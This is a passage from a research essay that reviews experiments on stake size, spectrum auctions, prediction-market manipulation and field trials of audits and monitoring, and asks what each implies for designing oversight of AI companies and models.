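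Forecasters expected larger gains than the bonuses produced. Enke and colleagues showed the unpaid results to 68 people, 45 of them researchers and the rest Harvard students, and asked them to predict how the bonuses would affect performance. On average, they predicted that it would rise by about 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one.

Enke and colleagues suspect that solving most of these problems depends more on looking at them the right way than on effort. Another minute on the bat-and-ball problem can be enough to notice that a 10-shilling ball makes the total 120, but extra time may not help somebody who doesn't know how to combine a base rate with a test result. Students who spent an extra minute on a problem were only about one percentage point more likely to solve it.

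If reviewers in a low-stakes pilot misread alarms because they ignore base rates, the organisers shouldn't expect higher stakes to correct this. Changing how the problem is presented may help much more. At the small bonus, giving the base-rate problem as counts of people, with a diagram, raised correct answers from 11% to 25%, while multiplying the pay by a hundred didn't improve answers to the version in percentages. The students worked alone for about an hour, without training, whereas an institution with a lot at stake can hire a statistician. The experiment doesn't show how much that would help.

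### Fairness and generosity

In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) suggests how to divide a sum of money with another (the responder). If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. In industrialised countries, proposers offer 40–50% on average, and responders often refuse offers below 20–30%, although two people who cared only about money would settle on the smallest possible offer. In the dictator game, the responder can't refuse, and proposers give about 28% on average.

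*Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 comparisons of low and high stakes from 21 papers, with 3,233 participants in all. It measured each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the average offers divided by the standard deviation. The effect was practically zero in the ultimatum game, at 0.02. In the dictator game it was 0.14, meaning people gave a slightly smaller share when more money was at stake.

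Most of the dictator studies raised the stakes very little. In the median one, the high stake was $20 and the low stake about a quarter of that. The effect seemed to grow with the gap, and Larney and colleagues fitted a line to it:

d = −0.048 + 0.243 × log₁₀(high stake ÷ low stake)

A hundredfold rise gives d = 0.44, a medium-sized effect. Going from a $5,000 grant to a $20 million programme is a 4,000-fold rise, and the line gives about 0.83 for that, a large effect. But no dictator study in the collection went beyond a hundredfold, and the slope is only borderline significant, so the 0.83 is little more than a guess.

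Offers in the ultimatum game barely moved when the stakes rose. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016), in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, surveyed this literature, found no consistent result, and suggested that opposing forces may be partly responsible. With a larger pot, each percentage point offered costs the proposer more money, which pushes offers down. The proposer also loses more if the responder refuses, which pushes offers up. If that is right, steady offers depend on the threat of refusal and would fall if responders stopped refusing.

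Responders in ultimatum games stop refusing unfair offers when refusal means giving up enough money. This had been hard to observe because proposers seldom make offers unfair enough to test it. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment designed to produce many low offers, run in north-east India with pots from 20 to 20,000 rupees (about $0.41 to $410). As the pot grew, the rate of refusal approached zero. Refusing a tenth of the smallest pot meant giving up 2 rupees, while refusing a tenth of the largest meant giving up 2,000 rupees, or about twenty days' wages there. It probably takes a very large pot to change responders' behavior, however, because people in earlier experiments kept refusing unfair offers even after the stakes were raised substantially.

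This is the most worrying of the bargaining results for oversight, because a responder resembles an overseer who must give something up to say no. An outside evaluator who criticises a model may lose the next contract, and a panel member who blocks a release may lose the seat. If people risk almost nothing by refusing during a pilot, the organisers will probably overestimate how often the same people would refuse later.

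Extreme generosity also becomes rarer as stakes rise. In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021) told Spanish students that they might win a prize of €5, €100 or €1,000, and asked them to commit in advance to giving a share of it to charity. The average share was 48% for the €5 prize, 26% for €100 and 22% for €1,000. Only 2% of students committed the whole prize at €1,000, about 30 percentage points fewer than at €5.

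Even so, the students promised an average of €220 out of €1,000, which was about a month's pay for someone their age. About 10% of them split the money equally at every level, and the proportion who gave nothing was no higher at €1,000 than at €5. A pilot with €5 prizes would have correctly shown that most people share, but it would have been badly misleading about how many would give up everything. However, the students didn't know their chances of winning, so anyone who thought a €1,000 prize was unlikely could make a generous promise without expecting to have to keep it.

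Trust follows a similar pattern. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to send back. *Does stake size matter in trust games* found that players in rural Bangladesh sent a smaller share as the stakes rose, but most still sent a substantial share when the stakes were very large.

### Lying for money

Much of AI oversight relies on companies to report things the overseer cannot easily see, such as how a model behaved in an internal test. Experiments on lying come closest to this situation. In the most common design, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and is paid more for a higher one. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but researchers can compare the whole group's reports with what a fair die would produce.

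Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this type, covering 44,390 people in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a coin toss paid $1 for heads and nothing for tails, people who reported honestly would average 50 cents each, and people who always reported heads would get $1. The average in the data corresponds to 62 cents.

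The amount of money at stake made hardly any difference to what participants reported. The maximum gain from lying ranged from a few cents to $50. Abeler and colleagues scored reports on a scale where 0 is what an honest group would earn and 1 is the maximum, and the average was 0.234. Each additional dollar changed the score by −0.005 in comparisons between studies and by +0.003 in comparisons between treatments within a study.

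Both slopes are tiny, but they give opposite predictions when extrapolated to larger sums. A slope of +0.003 per dollar implies that everybody would lie to the maximum at about $250, while a slope of −0.005 implies that lying would disappear before the temptation reached $50. Neither prediction is believable. The meta-analysis is strong evidence that people lie about as much for $50 as for $1, but it provides almost no evidence about how much they would lie for $50,000.

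To find out why people hold back, Abeler and colleagues ran experiments with more than 1,600 participants. In one, a computer made the random draw, so the researchers could later see who had lied, although participants stayed anonymous and faced no penalty. People exaggerated significantly less than when the draw was private. In another, participants drew from an urn. When the researchers raised the frequency of the high-paying result from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points, presumably because a claim to have drawn that result had become more believable. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to look honest.

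The wish to look honest matters a great deal when the reward is larger. Kajackaite and Gneezy's 2017 experiments, which included a $50 reward for lying, compared the ordinary die roll with a version in which participants first thought of a number and then reported whether the die had matched it. Someone might conceivably see the die, but nobody could check which number a participant had thought of. Larger rewards led to more lying only in the version where lies could not be exposed.

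A plausible explanation is that a large reward increases both the temptation to cheat and the fear of looking like a cheat, so the two roughly cancel as long as exposure remains possible. If so, a regulator who sees honest reports in a small trial needs to know whether the companies thought anyone could check them. If the regulator can inspect the original test logs during the trial but has to rely on a company's summary afterwards, companies may not stay honest, and larger rewards would make the problem worse.

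The type of lie also seems to matter. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) analysed 565 experiments of four kinds and found that, overall, the size of the reward did affect dishonesty. It also found substantial publication bias and results that differed by design. Reward size mostly had no effect in die-roll studies, but larger rewards produced more lying in some studies of sender–receiver games. In a sender–receiver game, one player knows which of two options is better for the other and sends a message about it, and the other player chooses without seeing the payoffs. A company telling a regulator that its model is safe is much closer to this than to reporting a die roll. The comparison is reassuring in one way, because a lie in this game usually takes money from another participant, and some people who would cheat an experimenter won't do that.

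Researchers are still testing whether incentives affect lying. *Incentives and lying in the cheating game* (Gneezy, Phuchada and Wellsjo, 2026) registered a further test using a die roll. Stakes may also change behaviour outside the decision that an experiment measures, and a pilot that recorded only that decision would miss the change. *High stakes* reports that a 500-fold increase in stakes left cheating rates largely unchanged in a large online sample, but people who resisted the larger temptation then gave a smaller fraction of their earnings to charity, as if they had already done their good deed.

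### What stays the same and why

In these experiments, raising the stakes has the least effect on mistakes people make because they don't know how to solve a problem, since effort alone doesn't give them the understanding they lack. It has the most effect on behaviour that costs more as the pot grows. Responders stop refusing unfair offers, and donors stop giving everything away. Offers in the ultimatum game and reports of die rolls stay steady on average, but perhaps only because the risk grows along with the temptation. Steadiness of that kind isn't a fixed trait, since a change in the risk could end it.

 

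Even the largest payoffs here are small beside the stakes of AI oversight. The $20 million programme is worth more than 150,000 times the $130 bonus in Nairobi, and no team of professionals would plan an attack for that bonus. Participants also did each task with little or no preparation and couldn't hire help, whereas a company can spend months on a submission, try out several versions and have lawyers check which omissions are legal.

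The experiments also pay the person who makes the decision, whereas many of the consequences of oversight decisions fall on other people. A reviewer on a fixed salary may earn the same whether a model turns out to be safe or disastrous. That reviewer is like the group with no bonus in Enke and colleagues' experiment, however much depends on the answer. Believing that a decision matters to others might still make people more careful, and trials of people supervising AI can test this directly.

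Finally, the average behavior of ordinary participants is a poor guide to how people trying to defeat a mechanism would behave. Abeler and colleagues excluded experiments that let people choose whether to take part after learning the rules, which makes sense for measuring how honest people are in general, but attackers do make that choice after learning the rules. If one company in twenty is willing to falsify its safety tests, the honesty of the other nineteen won't protect anyone from that company's model.

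## Auctions, matching systems and prediction markets tested small and used large

Economists have tested some institutions on students and then used them with companies that could study the rules for months and hire experts. The best-documented case is the US sale of radio spectrum in the 1990s. In *Building economic machines*, Guala (2001) counts it among the few examples of economic engineering that have been widely acclaimed and copied.

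### Selling the airwaves

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American radio frequencies, used to hand out licences after hearings or by lottery. In 1993 Congress told it to hold auctions. Mobile phone licences were awkward to auction because a licence for Los Angeles was worth more to a company that also held San Diego, and because nobody knew how many people would buy the phones. If the FCC sold the licences one at a time, a company bidding for Los Angeles would have to guess whether it would get San Diego later.

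Economists advising the phone companies, among them Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, proposed a simultaneous ascending auction. All the licences go on sale at once. In each round, companies can raise the top bid on any licence by at least a set amount, and everybody sees the new bids. Bidding stays open on every licence until a round passes without a new bid on any of them. A company that is outbid for Los Angeles can therefore bid on other licences instead, and it can learn from its rivals' bids what they think the licences are worth. Companies that hold back from bidding lose some of their right to bid later.

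Game theory justified each of these features, but no model covered all of them together, let alone the details of the software. Charles Plott, an experimental economist at Caltech, tested such details in experiments with paid students.

In a real sale, nobody can see what a licence is worth to each company, so nobody can check whether it went to the one that values it most. In a laboratory, experimenters can check because they set the values themselves and pay participants accordingly. In an example from Guala's *How to Do Things with Experimental Economics* (2007), ten buyers can each redeem one unit of a good for 35 tokens and twenty others for 15. Twenty sellers can each supply a unit at a cost of 10 tokens and ten others at a cost of 30. The best possible result is twenty trades, with a total gain of 10 × (35 − 10) + 10 × (15 − 10) = 300 tokens. A set of trading rules that produces a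 gain of 270 tokens is 90% efficient, and experimenters can change one rule at a time to see whether efficiency rises.

*Laboratory Experimental Testbeds* (Plott, 1997) describes tests that began while the FCC was choosing its broad auction rules, continued as programmers wrote the bidding software, and helped officials run the first auctions. The tests exposed faults in the rules and the software while they were still easy to fix. In some versions, prices rose into a bubble when participants could tell who was still competing. Plott warned that in a shared room even the click of a key might reveal this.

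The first auction, in July 1994, sold ten paging licences for $617 million. Ferreira, in *Economics and the success of the spectrum auctions*, puts the total raised at about $20 billion. Similar licences drew similar bids, which suggests that companies could switch between them as the designers had hoped. The revenue is weaker evidence of success, because companies can pay a lot for the wrong licences.

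### Building the market to match the test

Guala's *From the Laboratory to the Outside World* (2005) argues that results from Caltech students could be expected to hold for phone companies because market designers, unusually, can shape the real institution to resemble the experiment. He compares this with making a television set. Engineers test the tube in a laboratory and then seal it in a plastic box to preserve the conditions it needs. The FCC could likewise require every bidder to use the rules and software that Plott had tested. In Pearl and Bareinboim's terms, the designers removed differences between the two settings instead of correcting for them.

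The bidders also came to resemble the players in the theory. Ken Binmore, who helped design Britain's mobile phone auction in 2000, observed that every company in it had a game theorist advising it. The larger stakes there brought in people who understood the rules and told their clients how to profit while following them.

The match had to include very small details. Guala retells a story from Peter Cramton, an economist who advised one of the bidders in the first American auctions. Companies that held the top bid would pretend to bid again to hide who was leading. This often failed because real bidders asked for written confirmation, which an assistant had to cross the room in public view to fetch. In round 18 the FCC let everybody ask for a confirmation, whether or not they had bid. Observers could still tell real bids from fake ones because staff folded the sheets differently.

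Morett (2019), in *How To Build An Auction Machine*, credits the experimenters' practical knowledge for much of the auctions' success. If that is right, another organisation could copy the written rules exactly and still get a worse result.

When nobody can make the real setting match the experiment, Guala (2003), in *Experimental Localism and External Validity*, recommends naming the specific setting, listing how it differs from the experiment, and checking whether each difference would produce an error. A check is good evidence only if it would probably have given another result had the difference mattered.

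A difference in the number of bidders can enormously change how much an auction raises. Britain's auction raised £22.5 billion, or about €650 per head. Later that year Switzerland held a similar ascending auction for four licences. Companies merged or withdrew until only four bidders were left, so none had a reason to outbid another, and the government received about €20 per head. Binmore and his co-designer Paul Klemperer concluded that the worst mistake is to take an auction design "off the shelf".

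### What went wrong with real bidders

Companies soon learned to use their bids to threaten one another. In an auction that began in 1996, US West and a smaller company, McLeod, were competing for licence number 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. Most bids were in round thousands of dollars. US West then bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two Iowa licences that it had shown no interest in and McLeod had been about to win. McLeod recognised the Rochester licence number in the last three digits and stopped bidding for Rochester. The FCC later made bidders choose from a menu of amounts so that they could no longer put messages in the digits.

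The tests of the FCC's rules had not prevented this signalling and retaliation, but experimenters may already have known it could happen. Knowledge Problem's *FCC Auction Design* discusses a review by David Porter and Vernon Smith, who say that laboratory auctions had already shown similar behaviour. If so, the designers made too little use of existing evidence.

A more expensive failure began in 1996, when the FCC let small companies pay for their licences in instalments. One of them, NextWave, won licences with bids of about $4.7 billion, then went bankrupt. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that the FCC could not cancel the licences over the missed payments. Participants in a laboratory auction pay what they owe before they leave, so a test of the bidding rules would be unlikely to reveal this problem.

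Researchers kept running laboratory experiments as problems appeared. Banks, Olson and colleagues found in *Theory, Experiment and the Federal Communications Commission Spectrum Auctions* that several of the FCC's rules made its auctions less efficient. Porter and Smith had long wanted the FCC to let companies bid for packages of licences, but it held back because the design was complicated and many commenters opposed it. The FCC eventually ran a major auction with package bids. According to *Veconlab*, the designers had refined the rules in tests with paid participants.

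### A mistake that carried over

Laboratory evidence can also correctly predict that people will misuse a mechanism. Many school systems assign places by deferred acceptance. Each student applies to their first choice, and each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, where they may displace a student the school had provisionally kept. This continues until no rejected student has a school left to try. Because every acceptance is provisional, ranking an unlikely school first doesn't hurt a student's chances at their second choice, so the best strategy is to rank the schools honestly, whatever anyone else does.

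In a 2006 experiment, Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez told each participant how much a place at each imaginary school would pay, so the researchers knew everyone's true preferences. Under deferred acceptance, 28% of participants misreported their preferences in one version and 44% in another, often by ranking a school where they had priority above schools they preferred.

Some people misreport their preferences even when they have more to lose than the few dollars at stake in the experiments. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer studied the system that assigns applicants to graduate psychology programmes in Israel, where a career may depend on the result. Researchers usually can't detect misreporting in real admissions because they don't know what applicants want. But here applicants could list the same programme twice, with and without a scholarship, and hardly anybody would prefer the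 place without the money. About 19% ranked the unfunded place higher or left the funded one out, although the organisers had told them that honest ranking was best.

The percentages are not comparable because the Israeli figure counts only one blatant type of misreport. Weaker applicants misreported more often, and many of them would not have won a scholarship if they had reported truthfully, so most of these mistakes probably did not change the applicants' results. Still, the same error appeared in both places, which fits the Nairobi experiments, where most reasoning errors remained despite much larger bonuses.

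### Paying people to distort a forecast

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if some event happens. If the price is 62 cents, someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects to gain 8 cents per contract, so they buy and push the price up. People who think the chance is lower than 62% sell. Observers read the resulting price as a probability, but it can be biased. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that political prices on two large exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, are often too close to 50%. Some blockchain organisations let market prices determine their decisions.

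Anyone with money can push a market price away from its correct value, but other traders can profit by correcting it. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a model in which manipulation can improve forecasts. Traders in the model are unsure what price the manipulator wants. They have a reason to become better informed because they can profit from the manipulator's trades.

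Hanson, Oprea and David Porter had already tested manipulation in a laboratory experiment published in 2006. Each trader received a clue about an asset's value. In some sessions, the experimenters also promised half the traders a bonus that rose with the market price. Those traders made higher offers, but the others expected this and adjusted the prices at which they would trade. Prices stayed as accurate as in sessions without the bonus.

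This result is less reassuring than it looks, for two reasons. First, the manipulators had a reason to raise the price but no extra money for doing so. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) tested manipulators who had plenty of money and no interest in trading profitably, and found that they could destroy the market's value as a forecast. Second, the 2006 experiment built on a 1988 design by Plott and Shyam Sunder. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) reports a larger replication that largely failed to reproduce the key findings of that earlier work, although a modified design did combine traders' information well. If a market was already bad at combining information, finding that manipulators didn't make it worse is little evidence that markets can resist manipulation.

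Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, found that the mere suspicion of manipulation, even when no manipulator was present, led managers to distrust prices and choose worse policies.

Outside the laboratory, a distorted price can last for months. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, studied 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money that they could at the time convert into charitable donations. They randomly assigned each market to a bet that raised the price by five percentage points, a bet that lowered it by five, or no bet. They paid for the bets from their research budget and left out any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move. The bets opened a ten-point gap between the raised and lowered markets, which narrowed to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after thirty days and 5.6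 after sixty.

Other traders apparently undid only part of each bet because they treated the price as information. A trader who sees a price of 55% and suspects that others know something may raise their own estimate. Prices recovered 47% of the shock within a week when the same question also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, and 23% when it did not. This difference was only borderline significant. Prices also recovered faster in markets with more traders. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) similarly found in simulations that a rich, biased trader distorts prices for longer when others follow the herd and learn slowly.

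Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets whose currency traders could exchange for dollars. They spent $1,729 in all and moved each price by four points. The gap seemed to close faster than before but was still visible after six days. In markets with recent trading, prices recovered by roughly similar amounts whether people traded play money or dollars, so trading activity may have mattered more than the currency. The markets were still small and the attacks cheap. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that distortions might last longer in very large markets, where other traders would need far more money to reverse them.

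Attacks on such markets do cost more. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, estimate that it takes $0.7–1.0 million of trading to move a price by five points and have the news media cite it. They divide the typical amount of trading behind such a move by the observed rate of citation. The manipulator may lose less than this, because the contracts bought along the way may still pay out. A company with billions of dollars depending on public confidence in its model could afford this much trading, though a hobbyist couldn't.

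### Attacking the outcome instead

In all these experiments, manipulators could only trade the contract. Traders on Polymarket found that they could also change the outcome that determined its payout. In February 2026 the exchange launched a contract that paid $1 if the price of Bitcoin rose over a five-minute period. Somebody who held the contract could buy Bitcoin just before the deadline to push its price above where it had started.

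Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) found in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* that large Bitcoin orders began to arrive in the last ten seconds of these periods. A side with a 90–100% chance just before the deadline normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when an unusually large late order went against it. The researchers used patterns of profits to identify 821 accounts as likely manipulators. These accounts made $8.2 million from the affected periods in two months, mostly at the expense of ordinary traders.

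These attackers used their own money and had a direct way to earn it back. They needed the distortion to last only a few seconds, and part of the price movement reversed within ten seconds of the deadline. Rasooly and Rozzi's distortions lasted sixty days and earned them nothing. The duration of a distortion is therefore a poor measure of its harm. If an AI regulator relied on a market that forecast whether a model would pass a safety test, someone who could influence the test could exploit the same weakness.

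In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, soon calculated over the final minute, so pushing the price at the last moment had much less effect on the settlement. Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with the 79 days after. The accounts they had identified as manipulators made $7.4 million in the first period and $8,000 in the second.

### Conditions that AI oversight may lack

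Polymarket could fix its contract within weeks because outcomes arrived every five minutes and a public blockchain recorded every account's trades. The FCC also held a series of auctions and could change its rules between them. An AI company may release a major model only a few times a year, which would give a release panel far fewer chances to learn.

Experimenters could also measure success directly because they had chosen what each good was worth, whereas nobody can choose in advance how dangerous a real model is. Researchers can plant a known flaw in a model and see whether reviewers find it, much as Plott assigned known values to goods. But reviewers who find planted flaws may still miss flaws that arise on their own.

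An auction also restricts what participants can do. Bidders in the FCC's auctions entered a number, and when companies hid messages in those numbers, the FCC could make them choose bids from a menu instead. A company seeking approval for a model may choose which tests to run, how to describe them and what to leave out, and a regulator can't reduce all of those choices to a menu. The Bitcoin traders had even more freedom, because the exchange had no control over the market they used for their attack.

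Finally, the FCC owned what it was selling, and its rules had legal force. A company could not use the frequencies without a licence, and competition law applied to bidders who colluded. Even so, bankruptcy law let NextWave keep licences it had not paid for. An oversight panel that a company sets up voluntarily starts with much less power than the FCC had. Legislation could narrow this gap by making approval compulsory and requiring every company to use the same tested procedure. The spectrum auctions would then be a better guide, at least for the parts of the procedure that companies cannot bypass.

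## Field experiments on audits and monitoring, and what happened afterwards

Governments have legal power over many companies and officials, and economists have run randomised trials of different ways to use it. The factory owners, village heads and nurses in these trials had money or jobs to protect, and they could resist by bribing an inspector, hiding what they did or breaking the equipment. In some cases, researchers found out whether an early success would last by tracking the scheme for longer or having a second organisation run it.

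When a scheme stops working after an early success, people often say that it didn't scale. They may mean that the stakes rose, that the programme grew, that people had time to find ways around it, or that somebody else took over running it. These are different problems, and it helps to check which occurred before drawing a lesson about AI oversight.

### Auditors the polluter doesn't choose

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must submit an audit every year. Under rules dating from 1996, each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator had the power to strike off dishonest auditors and close factories that broke the rules, but auditors and factories told researchers that a report cost as little as $200, less than the cost of taking the measurements in it.

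Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial of a different system, which they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 small and medium-sized plants that needed these audits in the regions around the state's two largest cities. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, they made four changes:

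- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover proper measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers' readings.

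The researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants under the old system to find out how much auditors lied there. At these plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, often just below it. *Unique study reduces pollution in India while calling conventional auditing markets into question* (2013) reports that 59% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, while standard audits caught only 7%. The new system cut the share of false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest people.

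Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Some of that difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the plants that cut their pollution were the dirtiest ones, and they were still over the limit afterwards. These plants also faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% over the limit. Accurate audits seem to have changed a plant's behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

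Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the four changes separately. Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped, because reported pollution jumped just when this pay began. The researchers doubt that some of the changes would work alone. For instance, if plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would have reason to stay lenient despite the repeat visits, because leniency would bring in more work.

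The regulator later adopted much of this system. J-PAL, the research centre behind the trial, announced in *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that new guidelines require random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, adds that the regulator acted on the recommendation to pay auditors a predetermined fee. The revised scheme dates from January 2015 and cites the study.

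Few trials influence regulation so directly, but adoption doesn't show that the new rules work as well as the trial did, since the old rules also looked strict on paper. The regulator now has to do work that the researchers did during the trial, such as assigning auditors. The trial also tested all four changes together, so its results don't show what would happen if one of them lapsed. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects might weaken over a longer period, for example if the people who repeat the readings began to collude with the auditors.

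### Roads, receipts and relatives

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested audits of officials who were spending public money. A national programme in Indonesia gave villages grants of around $8,800, more than an average village's annual budget, for projects such as surfacing a dirt road. A project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In randomly chosen villages among the 608 in the study, officials learned before construction began that their project was certain to be audited.

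Olken then measured how much money had gone missing. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel they contained, and surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The difference between the estimated cost and the village's accounts was 27.7% of spending in villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit and 19.2% in villages that expected one. The estimated reduction ranges from about five to nine percentage points, depending on the statistical method. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* adds that many people considered the audit agency corrupt, which makes the result more encouraging.

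Some of the corruption may have shifted from taking money to favouring relatives in hiring. About 30% of households in the survey had a member who was paid to work on the road. When an audit was certain, the chance of getting such work rose by 8 percentage points for relatives of village officials and by 14 points for relatives of the project's head. The auditors inspected receipts and roads but didn't check for family ties. Officials might have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard, but Olken's evidence suggests favouritism is more likely. An evaluation that counted only missing money would have overlooked this change.

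Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when officials knew that auditors were coming. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but it was usually a missing receipt or a skipped procedure and seldom proof of theft. Prosecutions were rare, so the main threat to officials was that the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting. Audits worked best where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken estimates that an audit reduced missing spending to about 6% in those villages.

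He also tried having the villagers do the monitoring. Sending out hundreds of invitations raised attendance at meetings about the accounts by roughly 40%, but had little effect on the total amount missing. The invitations did reduce theft of wages, probably because workers came to defend their own pay, whereas no one in particular bore the loss when gravel disappeared.

In some villages, people also received anonymous comment forms. These reduced missing spending by roughly five to nine points when schools handed them out, but had no measurable effect when neighbourhood heads did. The heads apparently gave the forms to people who liked the project, since the comments were more favourable even though more money was missing. Anyone who had piloted the forms only through neighbourhood heads would have wrongly concluded that comment forms don't work.

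Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the data and found that villagers' participation had a large effect in villages without an audit, but that the effect disappeared in villages with one. They argue that people leave the monitoring to auditors they trust. If so, we can't estimate the combined benefit of two oversight mechanisms by adding up the benefits each showed in a separate pilot.

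Olken's audits happened once. He warns that officials who see the same auditors year after year may find them easier to bribe, and suggests that rotating auditors frequently might help.

### Nurses, time clocks and exemptions

A trial in Udaipur, a rural district in the Indian state of Rajasthan, ran long enough for researchers to see an early success disappear. In an earlier survey, government health posts there were closed 56% of the time, mostly because the nurse hadn't come in. Seva Mandir, a local charity, had already halved teacher absence in its own schools by monitoring attendance and basing pay on it. It then agreed with the government to try a similar scheme with nurses.

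In the scheme described in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Glennerster and Duflo, 2008), the nurse stamped a register three times on each monitored day, using a locked machine that printed the date and time. The charity collected the registers and passed the results to the government. If a nurse missed more than half of her monitored days in a month, the government would cut her pay for each absence. If she did so in a second month, the government would suspend her. These terms were not strict, since a nurse could miss half of her monitored days without penalty.

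The researchers measured attendance through surprise visits. These are the results for posts with a single nurse, whom the charity monitored on Mondays:

| Period | Monitored nurses present on Mondays | Other nurses present on Mondays |
|---|---|---|
| May–October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006–June 2007 | 43% | 43% |
| July 2007 | about 25% | about 35% |

The 30% figure is less certain than the others because surprise visits to the unmonitored posts began only in September 2006. Some posts also had a second nurse on a yearly contract, whom the charity monitored three days a week. The effect lasted longer at those posts, but it had also disappeared by mid-2007.

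The stamped registers didn't show a rise in unexcused absence, but nurses reported more broken machines and claimed more "exempt days", when official duties took them elsewhere. Some of the machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. A nurse with a broken machine didn't have to stamp until somebody replaced it, and nobody could replace it if she wasn't there.

A nurse's supervisors were supposed to verify each exemption, so nurses needed their help to get one. The supervisors wouldn't show the researchers their lists. The number of official meetings hadn't risen, and the extra exemptions were for surveys and vaccination work in the villages, which nobody could check. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the health administration had undermined its own scheme. The district head wanted the incentives, so health officials could hardly refuse them, but the nurses were pressing the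 officials to drop the incentives. Accepting excuses kept the nurses happy without openly defying the district head.

Nurses and officials had had time to learn how to avoid the penalties, while the money at stake for each nurse, the number of posts and the organisations in charge had stayed the same. Anyone who ended the trial in October 2006 would have reported that monitoring roughly doubled attendance. Even then, the number of patients at the posts hadn't risen, so it is doubtful that the scheme had improved anyone's health.

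The charity's scheme for its own teachers worked much better and lasted longer. J-PAL concludes that incentives quickly collapse if supervisors have any discretion over applying them. That may well be right, but teachers and nurses differ in many ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of who is in charge.

### The same contract from two employers

The Kenyan government wanted to hire extra primary school teachers on fixed-term contracts. Unlike its other teachers, who had permanent civil service jobs, contract teachers could lose their jobs for performing badly. Earlier trials in Kenya and India had found that such teachers raised test scores. A later trial in Kenya randomly assigned who ran the scheme.

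Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, randomly divided 192 schools into three equal groups. One group received a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, another received one on an identical contract through the Ministry of Education, and the third received none. Test scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools, while the effect in the ministry's schools was indistinguishable from zero.

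Differences in the teachers' qualifications and other measured characteristics explain little of this gap. A better explanation is that the ministry's teachers didn't believe the fixed term in their contracts would be enforced. A few months into the trial, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country, and the national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them. A fixed term gives teachers little incentive if they expect a permanent job however they perform. The dispute seems to have affected performance only in the ministry's schools. The ministry also made fewer monitoring visits and paid salaries later than the charity did, although only the late pay was associated with smaller gains in test scores.

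The trial therefore changed who ran the scheme while a much larger national programme was starting. Bold and colleagues can't fully separate the effects of the ministry's weaknesses from those of the political reaction to the national programme. A trial of 64 ministry schools in a politically quiet year might have gone better, but it would then have been a poor guide to what happened once the union had 18,000 jobs to fight over.

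The ministry did get good results from one version of the scheme, in which it hired the teachers centrally, paid them more and trained the schools' parent committees to oversee them. Scores rose by about half a standard deviation, but only four schools tried that version, so the figure is very uncertain. The national programme did not include the committee training.

Bold and colleagues point out that governments have successfully expanded other programmes that began as trials, such as giving schoolchildren deworming tablets. A tablet works much the same whoever hands it out, but a contract motivates a teacher only if the teacher expects the employer to enforce it. Most oversight mechanisms are like the contract in this respect.

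### Effects that were never there

A trial's early success can also be due to luck. Because people are more likely to publish successes, the published record will overrepresent lucky results.

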